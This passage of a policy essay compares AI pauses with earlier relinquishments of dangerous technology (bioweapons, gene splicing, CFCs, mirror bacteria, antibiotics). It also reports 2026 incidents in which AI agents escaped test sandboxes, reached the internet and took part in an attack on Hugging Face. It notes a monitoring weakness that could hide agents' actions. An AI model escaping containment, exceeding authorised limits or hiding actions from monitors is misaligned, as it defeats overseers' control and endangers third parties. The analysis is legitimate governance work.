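The argument would then rest on claims about particular technologies. Its supporters would have to show that one person or one accident could cause a catastrophe, that defences would not be ready in time, that people can identify the dangerous work in advance and separate it from the rest, and that enough people would stop doing it to lower the risk. These claims may all be true of one technology and not of another.

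The premises are most plausible for experiments that make dangerous viruses more contagious. The danger follows directly from the purpose of the work, a vaccine may arrive too late, and most of medicine could continue without them. Giving up nanomachines that copy themselves in the wild would sacrifice little at present but also achieve little, since nobody knows how to build them. General-purpose AI is much harder to judge because its useful and dangerous abilities overlap, many developers are competing, and the 2025 laboratory trial could not establish how much AI helps an attacker. Joy's reasoning therefore supports stopping particular lines of work better than it supports abandoning any of the three fields he named.

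Antibiotics and DDT remain relevant to Joy's fear, taken from Kaczynski, that people will grow more dependent on machines. Like resistance, this dependence could build up without any attack, accident or forbidden experiment, and banning the most dangerous designs would do little to prevent it.

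## What happened when dangerous technologies were given up or paused

Joy believed people could give up a dangerous technology because the United States had already given up biological weapons. Scientists and governments have also held back from doing some gene-splicing experiments, using chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and making a kind of bacterium that does not yet exist. These cases differ in what people gave up, who had to agree, whether anyone could check compliance, and what people could use instead.

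### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. As Joy saw it, these weapons took enormous effort to invent but were easy to copy, so American scientists were creating new threats to their own country.

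The United States also lost little by giving the weapons up. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them. The country already had a more reliable deterrent in its nuclear weapons, and Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that he would use them to answer a germ attack.

The country did not give up the knowledge either. Army scientists went on studying dangerous microbes to develop vaccines and other defences. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, similarly allows research but bars its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Joy's main precedent for giving up knowledge was therefore a ban on weapons.

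The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly worked on biological weapons. The Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, some of whom bred plague and anthrax bacteria that resisted antibiotics. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

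Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither government could reassure the other. Negotiators later spent years designing an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would expose companies' secrets without catching determined cheats. Joy had predicted the conflict over trade secrets a year earlier.

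The United States seems to have kept its renunciation, and most countries have never tried to build such weapons. But the largest biological weapons programme in history grew while the treaty prohibiting it was in force. That failure is serious because a single leak of a contagious disease could have killed far more people than the anthrax did.

### The gene-splicing moratorium

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind of experiment would have added genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins to bacteria that did not already carry them. Another would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter did not ask scientists to stop much of their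 other work in the field, although Dyson later praised biologists for stopping all gene splicing.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the danger. Researchers could do low-risk work in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier work required sealed rooms, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, or both. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

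Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, the scientists mostly knew one another, and they had to wait only months. They could do other experiments while they worked out how to resume safely.

Scientists found it harder to obey NIH's rules when more was at stake. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for rat insulin, used a ring of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. NIH relaxed most of its rules over the following years, as thousands of experiments caused no known outbreak.

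### CFCs

Thomas Midgley, who put lead in petrol, also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. They made refrigerators safer because they are neither flammable nor toxic, unlike several of the gases they replaced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays in 1978 but still allowed them in refrigerators, where they were harder to replace.

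British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments promised in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs. They then strengthened the treaty to end nearly all production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid to convert factories in poorer ones. Asthma inhalers had a temporary exemption, much as DDT has one for malaria control.

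A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce. Still, no country had to give up refrigeration to protect the ozone layer.

Compliance was also unusually easy to check, because scientists can measure CFCs in the air without entering a factory. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had risen since about 2012, even though countries reported almost no production. Another team traced roughly half the rise to eastern China. Emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

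The Montreal Protocol survived several years of cheating because ozone loss builds up slowly. CFCs, like DDT, do their harm gradually, so they are a poor guide to dangers where a single violation could cause a disaster. If inspectors first learned of a secret biological weapon by detecting it in the air, they would be too late to prevent its release.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, but cells build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

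The group urged scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Some members, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. This is closer to Joy's proposal than the renunciation of biological weapons is, because the scientists wanted to give up an entire line of research before it produced anything dangerous.

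The group was not giving up much, because it thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and wanted chemists to remain free to make individual mirror molecules. These molecules cannot reproduce, and they can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists disagree about how far such work can safely go, for example whether anyone should build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

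In 2026 nobody was known to have made a mirror bacterium. No treaty prohibited it, and the restraint still depended mainly on scientists and funders. That restraint has not really been tested, because nobody yet knows how to make one, but it will be if making one becomes much easier.

### Calls to stop or slow AI

The AI proposal closest to Joy's came in October 2025, in a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, signed it, among others. The companies building the most advanced models, known as frontier AI, continued to develop them.

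In 2026 much of the debate shifted from prohibition to the speed of development. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Amodei adopted the phrase two months later. Earlier in the year, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for compulsory testing and for government powers to block dangerous releases, as regulators can with aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed slowing development itself, without halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they had.

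Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei thought the second would need government support because there are legal obstacles to coordination between competitors.

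He said he had not supported the calls for a pause in 2023 because the models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. The biologists of 1974 had an equally clear use for a pause, but they needed only months.

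In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objected that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. The answer matters because an agreement with reliable inspections could remove the concern about authoritarian states, but not the objection that a pause would hold back AI's benefits.

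OpenAI moved in a similar direction. At a staff meeting in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). On 30 November the company published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and for continuing to build smarter AI. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

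OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate, but companies can compare scores only if they use the same text and method. It also does not directly measure whether a model can break into a computer or help someone make a virus.

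The Trump administration declined to slow development. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the United States would not slow down. The White House signed an accord on safety controls with leading companies that month, though it was voluntary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, noted at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing.

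### Pauses and withheld releases

A company pauses a technology when it stops work on it temporarily, withholds a release when it keeps a finished product from the public but still has it, and relinquishes a technology when it stops making it for good. News reports tend to call any delay a pause. In 2026, AI developers paused work and withheld releases.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again suspended training of its most capable models. During that pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and engineers repaired the weaknesses. The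 Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying it resumed training on 1 October.

The September pause had a definite purpose and seems to have made OpenAI's systems safer, though outsiders could confirm only part of this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

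Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. The company had given up one version for safety reasons but continued to develop the product.

Anthropic's record shows that a promise to pause may mean little once keeping it would hurt the company. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported that the company dropped the unconditional pledge in February 2026, and that its new policy would not require a pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. A pledge is most needed in that situation, since a company with a comfortable lead can wait without much risk anyway.

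Nine months later Anthropic voluntarily postponed a model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Some reports described a delayed release, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay that is about pretraining. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

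He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up nearly half its lead. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which would offset some of the delay, and that Anthropic might extend it if its security was still inadequate in January. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the company fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

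Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can tell when training starts, and that the prospectus for the company's stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have brought legal trouble, so even this hostile account accepts that something was probably postponed. That doesn't show that the delay made the next model safer, and the company will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

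In August, before most of these events, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the lull in AI development to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler added that AI companies had not formally agreed to follow either rule. Each company could resume whenever it liked, and competition gave it a reason to do so soon.

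### What the successes had in common

| Case | What people gave up | Who could check | What they could use instead | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Weapons, but not research | Nobody, reliably | Nuclear weapons, for the main powers | In the United States, but not in the Soviet Union |
| Gene splicing | Some experiments, for months | Colleagues and funders | Other experiments | Yes |
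| CFCs | A group of products | Anyone measuring the air | Other chemicals | Mostly |
| Mirror bacteria | An organism nobody can yet make | Colleagues and funders, in part | Mirror molecules | So far |
| AI training in 2026 | Some training, for days or weeks | Mainly the company itself | Existing models and smaller experiments | Until the company resumed |

People most readily gave up things that were narrow in scope and that they could do without. Frontier AI currently meets neither condition, because the useful and dangerous abilities of a general-purpose model are hard to separate and developers' investors expect new models. The biologists at Asilomar didn't have to consider shareholders on the scale of Anthropic's, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News.

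More encouragingly, only a few companies can train the most powerful models, just as a few companies made most CFCs. But these companies are concentrated in the United States and China, and Amodei estimated that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-year American pause would therefore not delay the technology much unless China cooperated or its developers depended on copying American advances.

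Inspectors could check large training runs by tracking the computer chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" that combines a register of advanced chips, checks on their buyers, export controls, and hardware that blocks computation beyond a set limit. One co-author is from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, but the paper describes the obstacles openly. Some of the hardware does not exist in a usable form, and governments have not agreed to any of these measures.

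A cap on computation would also weaken over time. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and a dangerous model needs 8 × 10²⁵ today. If better methods halve the requirement every year, training that model will be legal in three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the cap as methods improve. Each reduction would bring smaller data centres within the rules, so inspectors would have more places to watch. The chemists who monitor CFCs have an easier job because a molecule of CFC-11 does as much damage now as it did in 1987.

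A narrower target may be more practical. Amodei wants the law to limit the speed of full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Under his proposal, Diario TI reports, a company with a much more capable new model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days. If each generation took 120 days to develop and the wait simply added to that, a company would produce 3.0 generations a year with no wait, 2.7 with a 14-day wait, and 2.0 to 1.7 with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The real slowdown would be smaller, since engineers could keep using older models during the wait.

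This resembles the gene-splicing moratorium more than a ban on AI would. It leaves most of the field alone, and people could still use AI to help build new models. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. Outside evaluators could judge such cases only if they saw the work in detail. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

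## Where the comparison with antibiotics and pesticides breaks down

People who draw lessons about AI from gene splicing, CFCs or antibiotics are reasoning by analogy. They take an old case that is fairly well understood, note its similarities to a new one, and conclude that something else about the old case will also hold for the new one. Joy argued this way when he included resistant bacteria in an essay about robots. Such an argument can fail even when the two cases have much in common.

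### What an analogy needs to support a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who in 1785 listed ways in which the other planets resemble the Earth. They orbit the sun and take their light from it, and several have moons. Reid thought it "not unreasonable" that they also had living inhabitants. The similarities were real, but having a moon is very weak evidence that a planet has life.

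Counting similarities can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple organisms might survive on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more now than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so microbes probably had a better chance on early Mars, even though it was less like Antarctica.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter requirements for comparing two cases. The cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the outcome, and the new case must not turn out to lack anything essential to the old one. For example, physicists developed a theory of how heat spreads by comparing it to a flowing fluid. By Hesse's standard, the comparison became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike water in a pipe, can appear and disappear.

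Her requirements would also exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because they attracted electricity in his laboratory and lightning resembled that electricity in twelve other ways. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those twelve similarities and attraction to pointed rods.

The philosopher Paul Bartha relaxed Hesse's conditions. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), he says that a good analogical argument must set out a clear relationship that could also hold elsewhere. The person making the argument first explains how the shared features are connected with the outcome in the old case, then checks whether anything about the new case breaks that connection. In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), Bartha says the key issue is whether the features that differ play an essential part in the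 old case. John Norton doubts that general criteria are much use, because every analogy depends on facts about the particular cases. Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule but thinks looser guidelines still help.

Judges reason in a similar way about precedents. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a maker of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a customer who became ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. She could not examine the contents before drinking. A later court applied the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not protect a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and knew about its faults. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the decision depended on his chance to inspect it.

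Denmark's ban on feeding avoparcin to chickens was the clearest success among rules on antibiotic use. It worked because the harm grew with the total amount of the drug used, and officials could find out who was using it and make them stop. No single farm could do irreparable damage, so there was time to correct the mistake, and farmers lost little by obeying. A difference between avoparcin and AI weakens the case for stewardship if it removes one of these conditions.

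A case for giving up dual-use AI needs its own precedent. Nobody gave up antibiotics, so the nearest example is the American decision to stop using DDT on farms. Ordinary use of DDT did lasting damage, farmers had substitutes, and the government could stop sales.

### Comparisons that need less similarity

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is software that private companies develop for uses across the economy. Governments also disagree about the dangers of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima had made the danger of nuclear weapons plain. Hatz accepts these differences but finds the comparison useful in ways that do not depend on close similarity.

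Some strategists have borrowed from nuclear history by adapting mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rival governments hold back because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Nuclear history can also teach people what to avoid. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. A proposal that fixed one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason. The history also widens the range of policies that people will discuss. International control of AI chips looks less outlandish because officials once seriously considered international control of the atom.

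Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* distinguishes predictive analogies from conceptual ones. Roughly, a predictive analogy supports a forecast about the new case, while a conceptual one supplies ideas for describing it. Mutual assured malfunction is a conceptual analogy, so someone can find the idea useful without believing that AI will produce a cold war.

Hatz's defence works less well for cautions, because a caution is a prediction. The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if whatever made it fail would also be present in an AI agreement, so it has to pass Bartha's test like any other prediction. Comparisons that only widen the range of options don't have to pass the test, but they give no reason to choose one option over another.

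One warning from the history of antibiotics does apply to AI. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, describes how Britain restricted the sale of penicillin in 1947, two years after Fleming's warning. By then, both American doctors and British experts understood that resistance was possible. Yet the United States licensed antibiotics in animal feed in 1951, and Parliament amended the British law to allow it in 1953. "May I ask whether we have all gone mad", one member said of giving penicillin to pigs. A government that has acted early on a danger may relax its rules when somebody finds a profitable new use. The same could happen with AI, because new uses are clearly profitable and governments clearly want the money.

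### Harm that somebody intends

Mr X, the careless patient in Fleming's lecture, did not want to kill his wife, but someone who asks a chatbot how to spread a disease may well want to kill people. Amodei's argument about biological weapons depends on there being such people, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe also distinguish misuse from harms that nobody intends.

This difference undermines the gentler kinds of stewardship, such as campaigns and prescribing guidelines. These work on people who would rather not do harm, like a doctor who has a reason to prescribe less of a drug after learning that it breeds resistance. Learning that a model is dangerous gives a terrorist a reason to use it. Cutting average use also achieves little when one successful attack would be enough. This does not weaken the case for relinquishment, which Joy proposed partly because of malicious people, but the comparison with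 antibiotics gives that part of his case no added support.

Stewardship has never relied on goodwill alone, however. Some methadone patients would have sold their doses, so pharmacists watched them swallow the drug, and deaths fell. Intent to harm can also justify stronger measures. Most people would object to jailing a patient for taking an unnecessary antibiotic, but not to jailing someone who was preparing an attack. But a modest obstacle may be enough to stop a patient who sells methadone for money, while a person planning mass murder will probably go to more trouble to get around it.

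An attacker's malice also changes the defender's task less than one might expect. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, and one in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from a drug. About ten will survive, although none of them planned to. The drug has to work against every variant that happens to exist, much as a chatbot's filter has to work against every phrasing that users try. People can also plan ahead. They can study a filter, work out how to get round it before their first attempt, and tell others how they did it.

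### Drugs that stop working

The danger with penicillin was that it would stop working, whereas a model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers does harm when it works. When the British government brought its penicillin bill to Parliament, the health minister, Aneurin Bevan, explained that taking small amounts over a long period could make an organism resistant to the drug's "beneficent effects". One member objected that controlling a substance that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug was a novel step (Stewart).

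The difference matters a good deal for relinquishment. Suppose that an antibiotic saves V lives a year for T years, until resistance makes it useless. Its total benefit is

V × T

Overuse shortens T, but the total cannot fall below zero unless resistant bacteria are deadlier than the ones people faced before the drug existed. Joy did call them much more dangerous, but the main reason is that drugs no longer kill them. Giving up the antibiotic at the start would have produced a total of exactly zero, so relinquishment could not have been the better choice. If a technology also causes D deaths by working, its total is

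V × T − D

which can be negative. Antibiotics are therefore a poor example for Joy, who wanted to give some technologies up. They are no better for his critics. Few people regret the discovery of penicillin, but that shows only that V × T was large, and it gives no information about D for another technology.

AI developers also have less to gain from following stewardship rules than farmers and hospitals do. Australian cotton growers who planted refuges kept their own seed effective, and a hospital that saves its Reserve antibiotics can use them on later patients. A developer that restricts a dangerous ability may protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit, but the restriction does not make the ability last longer.

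This objection is weaker against the comparison with pesticides than against the comparison with antibiotics, because DDT harmed birds while it was still killing insects. The persistence that kept it active for months on a bedroom wall also made it build up in food chains.

The comparison with antibiotics also works better if the medicine stands for a safeguard instead of an AI model. Chassang makes this comparison, with misbehaving agents as the bacteria. There is still a case for stewardship, but it means using the safeguards carefully.

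### Withdrawing a product

US senator Richard Blumenthal has proposed using the regulation of medicines as a model for AI. *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* acknowledges the idea's appeal and notes that many companies already work this way, reviewing projects at each stage, testing systems before launch and monitoring them afterwards. But monitoring a medicine after launch is useful largely because the manufacturer can withdraw it if something goes wrong, and the paper's objection is that AI can't be recalled in the same way.

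The objection that AI models cannot be withdrawn the way chemicals can is correct only for models with published weights. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone has released the weights. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off for every customer at once. That is easier than withdrawing a chemical, since governments still have old stocks of DDT to store and destroy.

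How soon this becomes a problem depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about a year in 2024. In 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average of about three months. Amodei estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months, which matters here because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. His figure covers closed Chinese models too, so the open-weight lag could be somewhat longer. The lag in a particular dangerous ability may also differ from the lag on general tests.

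Even a year is short compared with the decades for which doctors have managed some antibiotics. If a developer allows only approved customers to use a dangerous ability, someone else may publish a model with a similar ability within a year. After that, officials cannot find all the users and make them stop, and Denmark succeeded partly because its officials could. This may be the most serious difference for stewardship. It also weakens relinquishment after publication, because people cannot give up a model that strangers have already copied. Before publication, it strengthens relinquishment, because an irreversible step calls for more caution than one a developer can easily undo.

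One could reply that people never managed to recall the harmful part of the older technologies either. British doctors nearly stopped prescribing sulphonamides, but the resistance genes remained in *E. coli*. DDT stayed in people's body fat after American farmers stopped spraying it. Bt seed is even more like AI because a farmer can grow more of it. Some Indian growers planted unapproved Bt cotton, which the official seed companies had not sold them and could not take back.

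This reply preserves the comparison but isn't very reassuring, because the pink bollworm soon became resistant in India. Model weights are even easier to copy than seed, since anyone can duplicate them in hours without waiting for a harvest. But the largest models need expensive computers to run, which excludes some of the people who could download them. Unlike resistant bacteria, which keep evolving, published weights also don't improve by themselves.

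### Years and months

Researchers saw penicillin-resistant bacteria during clinical trials in 1942, three years before Fleming's lecture. *Staphylococcus aureus* is a common cause of wound infections. Stewart writes that within a few years of the war, most of these infections in hospitals were resistant, but resistant strains were still rare elsewhere. By the late 1960s, more than 80 per cent of these infections were resistant, both in and outside hospitals. Stewart regards this slow spread as a notable difference from AI. Makrehchi argues that AI has to be governed at "software speed", and that traditional treaties may be too slow for this.

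The faster a change happens, the fewer chances anyone has to detect it. In the earlier model of resistance, the resistant share took 46 months to rise from 1 to 50 per cent, so a laboratory that tested once a year would have had three or four chances to notice the rise. AI developers may release new models every few months, and an ability missing from one may be present in the next, so evaluators may get only one chance to find it before customers do.

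Governments move slowly compared with AI. Sixteen years passed between Parliament's decision to allow antibiotics in feed and the Swann Committee's recommendation to limit them. Stewart thinks this was still quick enough to avoid the worst outcome, because the problem also grew slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every six months. During a three-year inquiry it would grow 64-fold, and the committee's report would describe systems that few people still used.

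The difference weakens the case for stewardship, which needs time to find mistakes and correct them. It also weakens the case for broad relinquishment, because agreements take time to reach. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs. A short pause by one company is less affected, since the company can start it at once.

Disagreement among experts can add to the delay. In 1947, every expert the British government consulted thought unrestricted sale of penicillin would be a grave danger. By contrast, Stewart cites a 2022 survey in which 18 per cent of machine learning experts thought aligning AI with human intentions was not a real problem or not an important one. The comparison is a little unfair, because about four chosen advisers agree more easily than hundreds of survey respondents, and opinion about AI may have changed since 2022.

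A problem that develops slowly is easier to correct only if somebody is measuring it, and people failed to use much of the time they had to respond to antibiotic resistance. Stewart found no study that measured resistant strains outside hospitals before 1957. The bacteriologist Mary Barber tested restrictions on antibiotic use within a hospital, but her work attracted little notice. Scientists lost interest in resistance during the 1950s, possibly because companies were discovering new antibiotics so quickly.

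Resistance has not always been slow to appear, and *Social learning of prescribing behavior can promote population optimum of antibiotic use* (2018) states that the time between an antibiotic's introduction and the first resistance to it is getting shorter. But some responses to AI can be much faster than any in medicine. A developer can change a filter for all its customers in a day, while changing how doctors prescribe means persuading thousands of them.

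Makrehchi argues that no technological change has ever escaped control completely, because new institutions made even the most disruptive ones governable. But he adds that governing the printing press took decades, and his list of upheavals that societies absorbed includes the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third of Europe's population. If societies absorb AI only in the sense that they absorbed the plague, they will still have good reason to regret not acting sooner.

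### Uses on the label

Penicillin comes with instructions listing the infections it treats, and Bt maize kills a known range of insects. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of purposes. The critics whom Hatz reviews often object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons for this reason, and the objection also applies to comparing it with medicines and pesticides.

Stewardship that allows some uses and forbids others works less well for general-purpose AI models. The Stockholm Convention can permit DDT against malaria and forbid it on crops because an inspector can see whether it was sprayed on a bedroom wall or a cotton field. Misuse of a chatbot is harder to recognize because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, most of an attacker's questions would be ordinary biology questions. Relinquishment also works less well. American farmers could give up DDT and still control insects,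 but people who gave up a general-purpose model would lose thousands of harmless uses along with the dangerous ones.

Like general-purpose AI models, antibiotics had no well-defined purpose at first. In the 1940s manufacturers put penicillin into snuff, lozenges, lipstick and toothpaste. The drug's chemistry did not rule out any of these products. Legislators and officials drew the boundaries later, and by 1953 American patients needed a prescription for antibiotics. Governments can draw similar boundaries around products that contain a general-purpose model. For example, software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy has a clear purpose, and a regulator can measure how well it performs.

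Labels work for products that a company sells for a single job, but much less well for a chatbot whose users decide its purpose with each question. Even a clear label does not prevent all misuse. Stewart cites an estimate from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that close to half of antibiotic use outside hospitals is unnecessary or otherwise wrong. Those patients had prescriptions from doctors who could examine them, which is more supervision than a chatbot's users usually have.

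### Agents that act on their own

Penicillin has no effect until someone takes it, so rules about it can be addressed to doctors and patients, but an AI agent may do things its user never requested. Makrehchi calls the prospect of agents that plan, act and coordinate in open environments a change in kind. Chassang notes that agents, unlike bacteria, can reason ahead.

Several incidents in 2026 showed this difference, when AI agents under test reached computer systems outside the tests, although nobody had asked them to. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents from the same developer also responded differently to one another's behaviour, unlike tablets from the same packet of penicillin. Chassang quotes written reasoning in which one agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, noted that other agents were taking part, and decided to continue. Another agent called the attack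 "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and declined to join.

These incidents are hard to classify as deployment harm or capability hazard because several of them required both a misconfigured test and a capable model. If engineers had isolated the test properly, the agents would have stayed inside it, which suggests a deployment problem. But a weaker model would also have stayed inside, because it could not have exploited the mistake.

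A calculation shows how the two causes combine. Let m be the chance that a test has a gap in its isolation and c the chance that the model finds the gap and uses it. If tests are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n tests is

1 − (1 − m × c)ⁿ

The table uses invented numbers for a developer that runs 10,000 tests.

| Tests with a gap (m) | Chance that the model uses it (c) | Chance of at least one escape |
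|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 50% | 9.5% |

The engineers are as careful in the second row as in the first, but the better model makes an escape almost certain. To return to the original risk, they would have to make one-fiftieth as many mistakes. The deployment share therefore depends on how few mistakes a real engineering team can make over thousands of tests.

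The calculation also treats m as independent of the model, which is too optimistic. When OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out in September, the agents found previously unknown software flaws. A flaw that no one can find does little damage, but it can become a gap once a model is capable enough to find it. Engineers may therefore have to guard against more kinds of mistake with each new model, as well as make fewer of the familiar ones.

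This is a serious difference for stewardship, because restricting who may buy a model would not have prevented these incidents, which happened during the developers' own work. The incidents, rather than the history of antibiotics or DDT, give some support to the case for relinquishment. That support is limited, because the known damage fell far short of a catastrophe and OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses its agents found. The incidents are a better argument for suspending dangerous tests until the isolation is sound than for giving up AI agents altogether.

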